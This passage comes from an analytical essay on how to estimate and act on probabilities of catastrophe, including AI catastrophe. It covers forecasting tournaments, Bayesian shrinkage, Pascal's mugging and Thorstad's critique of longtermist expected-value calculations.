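Other changes helped more than training. In the opening week of the second year, untrained people who worked alone scored 0.46 (lower is better) and trained people who worked alone scored 0.42. Untrained people in teams scored 0.38, and superforecasters, who worked together in elite teams, scored 0.25. According to research reported in Commoncog's blog post *How the Superforecasters Do It*, only about a quarter of the improvement from the project's methods came from less biased judgement. Forecasters can therefore become more accurate without becoming much less biased.

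### Whether precise numbers carry information

The tournaments also provide evidence on whether a stated probability is more than a vague feeling expressed as a number. Officials often prefer words to numbers. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

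In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested what is lost by using such phrases. They rounded 888,328 of the project's forecasts to match common ways of talking about uncertainty, such as the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even though it might have helped by toning down overconfident answers, so the extra detail was not just noise. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that even rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate.

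Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in an earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, that nobody assigned some forecasters to use words and others to use numbers. The forecasts were rounded afterwards. People who had to choose a phrase from the start might have thought differently about the question. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a personal probability is always false precision. On questions like these, a forecaster's estimate of 35% usually contains information that "unlikely" would omit.

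### Three months or six

Some forecasters also respond better to scope. Early in 2012 it was unclear whether the Assad regime in Syria would survive. Mellers asked some forecasters how likely it was to fall within three months and others how likely it was to fall within six. Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*:

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months |
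|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% |

If the danger to the regime was the same in every quarter, a 15% chance over three months would imply 28% over six, which is close to what the superforecasters said. A 40% chance would imply 64%. The regular forecasters seem to have judged how shaky the regime looked and ignored the deadline, much as the shoppers in Atlanta ignored the number of birds. Tetlock makes the same comparison in his 2015 class. The Syrian case was unusually extreme, though, and regular forecasters paid some attention to the time frame in other questions.

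No forecaster saw both versions, so the superforecasters must have thought about the deadline without a prompt, rather than just making two answers consistent. This is encouraging for the case against intuition, because it shows that people can overcome this kind of neglect. But the project had picked superforecasters for their accuracy, so they may have done better because they calculated, or because they were unusually able, practised and interested in the subject.

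### Why the results may not carry over to catastrophe

Forecasters can only improve and demonstrate their skill on questions that can be settled. The questions Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. An AI catastrophe may be decades away, and its probability may be far below 10%.

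The 2022 tournament had only 38 scored questions, too few to test very small probabilities, and the Brier score barely penalises errors in them. A forecaster who says 1% for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance will almost certainly score 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002, while a perfect forecaster would score practically zero. Superforecasters in the tournament score 0.25 in the first week of a question, so nobody would notice a difference of 0.0002, even though the forecast was 100 times too high.

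Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for forecasts of existential risk, because it penalises errors among very small probabilities far more than the Brier score does. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a logarithmic score of −4.6 and one who said 0.01% gets −9.2, whereas both get a Brier score of nearly 2, the worst possible. They also suggest that forecasters practise on simulated worlds where probabilities below 1% have known answers. This could show who estimates small probabilities well, though skill in a simulation might not transfer to forecasts about AI.

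Long-range forecasting is a separate problem. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* notes that many scholars expect accuracy to fall, often steeply, as small errors compound over the years. The study scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists still beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. Some long-range expertise therefore exists, but nobody knows in advance whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting nuclear proliferation or border changes. Even the nuclear specialists had earlier cases to learn from, because some countries had already acquired the weapons.

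### Asking about one victim first

Forecasting tournaments test how well people estimate probabilities, but they reveal little about how much people value lives. In 2013, Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for scope insensitivity in donations, which they called unit asking. Before asking donors to help a group of needy children, a fundraiser asks how much they would hypothetically give to help one. A donor who says $10 and then learns that there are 20 children can see that $10 for all of them would be odd. Such donors rarely give the full $200, but they tend to give more than donors who heard only about the group. Hsee's team found this effect in both real and hypothetical fundraisers, and Hulda Karlsson and colleagues replicated it in 2020.

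Unit asking gets people to do a little multiplication, which makes their concern rise with the number of victims. It is the most direct evidence that calculation can reduce scope insensitivity, but it doesn't show that the larger donation is the right one. Unit asking makes people more consistent by raising what they give to the group, whereas the lesson Small and colleagues tested did so mainly by lowering what they gave to the single girl. Whoever designs the prompt can therefore influence whether people end up caring more or less.

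The method soon fails when applied to extinction. By its arithmetic, a person who would give one cent to save a stranger should give $80 million to save 8 billion. She will sensibly refuse, and she can't use the calculation to work out how much less to offer. The method may be more useful for comparing two programmes, since she can ask whether one that protects ten times as many people deserves close to ten times the money.

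### People who are good with numbers

If calculation improved judgement by itself, people who are better at it should be harder to mislead. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues found a troubling exception in an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, which they first reported in 2013. Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
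| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Many people conclude that the cream works, because 223 is the biggest number in the table. But 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm. People who scored higher on a numeracy test got this right more often.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Numeracy helped them mainly when the right answer suited their politics. When the obvious but wrong answer suited their politics, even highly numerate participants tended to accept it. The most numerate people on the left and right therefore disagreed more than the least numerate did.

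Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant found a similar pattern in 2020 when they asked Australians about climate change. Emil Persson and colleagues, who published their plan before running a replication in 2021, didn't find that numerate people were more partisan. It is therefore doubtful that skill with numbers makes bias worse. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that such skill doesn't reliably remove bias.

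Part of the original result also has an innocent explanation. It is reasonable for people to check a table again when it seems to contradict something they have good reason to believe, and numerate people are more likely to find the mistake when they do. The problem arises when people like their first answer and don't check it.

Kahan's experiment gave participants all the numbers, and only one answer was right. Someone who estimates the risk from AI also chooses the steps and the probabilities, so she has many more chances to stop when she likes the result. She could give her working to a colleague who hopes for the opposite answer. The colleague's opposite bias will make them look hardest at the steps she didn't question.

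## Theory: how far to trust a very large product

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that it is a mistake to act on an estimate just because it is unbiased. Suppose an analyst calculates that a project to make AI safer does a million times as much good per dollar as a typical charity. She guessed most of the inputs, but her guesses were as likely to be too low as too high, and a hostile colleague who checked every step found nothing wrong. By Karnofsky's argument, she is still not entitled to act on the result.

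### Shrinking a surprising estimate

One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers. If it ranked them by average review, a beer with three perfect reviews would beat one with hundreds of nearly perfect ones. The site therefore treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the overall average, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

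This is shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards what was believed before, by more the noisier it is. The earlier belief is called the prior. Karnofsky's general version assumes that the prior and the error in the new estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The revised estimate is then

revised = (prior/s² + new/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here s is the spread of the prior and e is the typical size of the error, both measured as standard deviations. Their squares are the variances, and each estimate counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance.

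Powers of ten are easier to work with when projects differ by factors of thousands. A typical charity is 0 on this scale, and a project estimated to be a million times better is 6. Suppose the analyst believes that about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one, so s is 1. Her calculation could easily be off by a factor of a thousand, so e is 3. The formula gives a revised estimate of (0 + 6/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9), or 0.6, which is about four times as good as a typical charity. If e were only 1, the revised estimate would be 3, or a thousand times as good.

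These revised figures are medians. Expected value is an average, and a small chance of an enormous benefit pulls the average up to about 43 in the first case and 3,800 in the second. But the same effect raises the average value of all projects to 14 times that of a typical project, so the project in the first case is only about three times as good as the average.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains another reason to distrust the highest estimate. Suppose ten projects all do no good, and an analyst's estimates of them contain random errors that are equally likely to go either way. Her highest estimate will be about one and a half standard deviations too high on average. People looking for the most important problem in the world compare many candidates, so part of the winner's lead is probably luck.

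### The prior is also a judgement

The beer site can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows the average value of "projects like this one", or which projects belong in that group. In the example, widening the spread of the prior from 1 to 3 raises the revised estimate from four times to a thousand times that of a typical charity. Beard, Rowe and Fox point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) that priors matter far more than usual in this field, because there is too little data to bring people with different priors into agreement.

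Karnofsky accepts that priors are hard to justify. He concludes that people should usually make the adjustment by intuition, because he thinks his intuition draws on more information than he could list. He concedes that people can use this as an excuse to believe what they like.

Shrinkage can also restore the scope neglect that the calculation was supposed to correct. If a person feels that most projects do about the same amount of good, her prior will have a narrow spread, and she will shrink every large estimate to nearly nothing. But she may feel that way only because she doesn't respond to large numbers.

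Experience can support a sceptical prior, though. Karnofsky reports that the more closely GiveWell examined estimates of what charities achieve, the more unwarranted optimism it found, much as auditors of public works did. This pattern is a reason to shrink estimates of what AI safety work achieves, but it is only weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another objection in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a normal curve suits extreme cases, even on a scale of powers of ten. In the example, such a curve gives odds of about 1 in a billion that a given project is a million times as good as a typical one. Suppose the analyst instead believes that 1 project in 1,000 is exactly that good and that the rest follow the original curve. Her rough calculation then raises the chance that she has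 found one to about 1 in 160. The project's expected value is now more than 6,000 times that of a typical project, compared with 43 times before. This difference depends on a belief about rare projects that nobody can easily test.

With better evidence, the result would depend less on the prior. Three independent calculations that all gave a factor of a million, each with an error of 3 orders of magnitude, would raise the revised median from 4 to about 32. But estimates about AI are rarely independent, since forecasters read one another's figures and often use the same arguments.

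### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Karnofsky's method lowers estimates that are surprisingly high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider reports that put the risk of a disaster surprisingly low. A scientist who calculates a risk of 1 in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that her argument is sound. The full risk is

(stated risk × chance the argument is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

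Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in a million. The scientist's calculated risk, which applies if the argument is sound, adds only about 1 in a billion. The full risk is therefore about a thousand times the calculated one, and it would be almost the same if the scientist had calculated 1 in a trillion.

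A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic.

The particle accelerator that Posner wanted to stop is a more direct example. The team at CERN needed about 30 steps to reach its bound of 1 in 500 million. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It relied partly on Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if Earth hadn't.

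However, when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they concluded that the risk was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion a year. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the result depends heavily on how high the risk is if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what that number is.

They still have a strong case against extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40 at a conference on catastrophic risks. The chance that someone has made a mistake is vastly greater. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model, but whose answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Someone who gave each analysis an even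 chance of being right would arrive at about half the higher estimate, however small the lower one was.

For AI, the correction matters most when a person multiplies together a long list of reassuring steps and gets a tiny risk. It could raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%. If there is a 50% chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% in that case, the overall risk is 3%. If the risk is 20% in that case, the overall risk is 12.5%. The correction also shouldn't be applied twice. A superforecaster who says 1 in a million may have already allowed for errors in her reasoning.

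The two methods are more similar than they seem, because the "risk if flawed" is what a person would believe without the argument, and so works as a prior. In both methods, an unreliable calculation should move her only part of the way from that prior, so her final estimate may be lower or higher than the calculated one.

### A stranger who wants five dollars

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. If his victim gives the threat a probability of 1 in 10^24, the stranger can threaten 10^30 people. The expected toll of refusing is then a million deaths, and the five dollars looks worth paying. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

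Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that, however much good a person can do for certain, a tiny chance of doing enough good is better. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is committed to it. The view is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Suppose a woman can save 1,000 people for certain. She may trade this for a 99% chance of saving 10,000, and then keep trading, each time multiplying the number of people by ten and the chance of success by 0.99. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them she will almost certainly save nobody, with only about a 1 in 500 million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people.

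Karnofsky thinks shrinkage solves the mugging. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and a claim of size X has an error as large as X, the revised value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so exaggerating the threat makes it less effective. But this works only if the error grows with the claim. In the earlier example, where the error stayed at three powers of ten, a claim of 10^60 would shrink to 10^6, and the mugger would gain by naming a larger number.

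A simpler solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad lists several proposed cut-offs: about 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 1 in 2 quadrillion from the philosopher Bradley Monton. But people can divide risks as they like. If a factory has 1,000 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone nearby, an inspector who used Borel's cut-off would ignore them all, though together they pose a risk of 1 in 10,000.

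People can also put an upper limit on how much value an outcome can have. The mugger then gains almost nothing by adding victims once he is close to the limit. But this makes scope neglect a principle, because a rescuer close to the limit would have almost no reason to save another billion people.

Another reply is that the mugger might be just as likely to kill people because he was paid as because he wasn't. Ord and colleagues say something similar to critics who fear that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that a pencil could destroy the world, so disaster seems equally likely whether or not someone drops it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This is sensible for pencils, but with 10^30 lives at stake, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would dominate the decision.

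Multiplying might not even produce an answer. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a game in which possible gains and losses grow as they become less likely. Their contributions to the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and adding them in a different order can give any total. Wilkinson argues that the future of humanity may resemble such a game, in which case the expected value of every action is undefined. Risk aversion might fix this, but could also weaken the case for prioritising the far future. He instead proposes a new way to compare such prospects, which supports that case even more strongly.

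### Is a 1% risk tiny?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is correct about the danger itself. A 1% risk of death is larger than most risks people insure against, and none of the cut-offs above would exclude it.

But someone deciding whether to spend money on AI safety needs the probability that the money will prevent a catastrophe, which is much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe itself. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that rate, $1,000 would have a 1 in 100 billion chance. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme than a single gift, because a donor who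 dismissed her own gift as a Pascal's mugging would have to dismiss voting too. People already act on probabilities smaller than the programme's 1 in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill note that cyclists wear helmets on a 35-mile ride to reduce a risk of death of about 1 in a million.

The expected benefit can be large even if we count only people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it saves 80,000 lives on average. If that chance costs $1 billion, each life costs $12,500, far below the $10 million that US agencies are prepared to spend to save one. It is above the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell estimated for saving a life with malaria nets. A donor would therefore need a higher probability, or some concern for future generations, to prefer AI safety, but wouldn't need to believe in trillions of future people.

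### Thorstad's case against astronomical stakes

Some writers do base their arguments on there being trillions of future people or more. Longtermists, who hold that the best actions are often those that most improve the far future, sometimes use a calculation by Bostrom. If Earth has a population of a billion for another billion years, there will be about 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

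In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts that future lives count equally and that people should maximise expected value, but still finds such estimates far too high. The first mistake is to treat the risk over a billion years as something people today can reduce directly. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century. Longtermists often put it at 15% to 20% for this century. Reducing the billion-year risk by even 1 in 100 million would therefore require the risk per century to fall about a hundred thousandfold and stay that low for ten million centuries.

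The second mistake is to ignore everything else that might end humanity. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries after this one. With 10 billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives, or five times the number of people alive today. The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large. Thorstad cites one projection in which births keep falling and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

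He shows the effect on a proposed $250 billion programme against biological threats. In the most favourable of the original models, the programme costs between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, and the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Malaria charities can save a year of life for about $100.

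Thorstad's correction is awkward for pessimists, because the more dangerous someone thinks every century will be, the shorter the future she can expect to protect by preventing one catastrophe. The correction doesn't change the value of saving people who are alive now, so it doesn't affect a calculation like Jones's.

Longtermists can avoid the correction if the danger is temporary. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it first. Together these lower the value of preventing a catastrophe only a hundredfold, from 10^16 lives to 10^14 (100 trillion). *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that people would face the danger from superintelligent AI once, not in every century, and that a benign system might protect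 them from other risks.

Thorstad replied in his 2025 post that assigning a probability to a scenario doesn't create evidence for it. Anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time. The hopeful scenario requires the risk to be high now, fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to give that combination a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 10^15. Each additional small probability also shrinks the product. If three separate assumptions each have a 1% chance of being true, Bostrom's 10^16 lives fall to an expected 10 billion.

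The comparison with Carol is unfair, because people want to avoid extinction and will try to reduce the risk, while hardly anyone wants her to rule. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell also points out that showing a scenario to be unlikely isn't enough, since even a 1% chance of it would dominate the expected value. But neither point shows that the chance is 1%. Bentham's Bulldog avoids this problem by raising the stakes to 10^52 lives or more, so that almost any probability would dominate. This is a weakness, which the mugger's threat shares, because a calculation that yields the same recommendation whatever the evidence can't help anyone weigh that evidence.

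### When to make up a number

The 1 in 100,000 figure for $1 billion of safety work is also a guess. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended calculating with such guesses in a 2013 essay, *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He knew the numbers would be rough, but he thought people often make bigger mistakes when they judge the whole question by intuition.

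Yudkowsky had warned against the habit in a 2008 blog post, *When (Not) To Use Probabilities*. He thought numbers should usually come from a numerical procedure, such as counting cases. A person who turns a feeling into "5%", calculates with it and adopts the result as her belief may lose useful information the feeling contained. He still thought stating probabilities could help people notice when their beliefs conflict.

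Both writers accept that intuition is biased, but Alexander worries more about how people combine what they know, while Yudkowsky worries more about where they get the figures. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for Karnofsky's post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, shared Yudkowsky's worry. He wrote in a comment that the language of expected values has a "dangerously seductive quality", because once people write numbers down, the caveats seem to disappear.

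An analyst can take both views seriously by working out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the US government can spend $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If it counts only its own 340 million citizens, it saves 3,400 of them on average, at about $294,000 each. If it values a life at $10 million, the guess could be 34 times too high before the spending stopped being worthwhile. A donor who counts everyone alive and compares AI safety with malaria nets has much less room for error. She would prefer the nets if the chance were 1 in 100,000 and AI safety if it were above 1 in 40,000, and nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to tell those apart.
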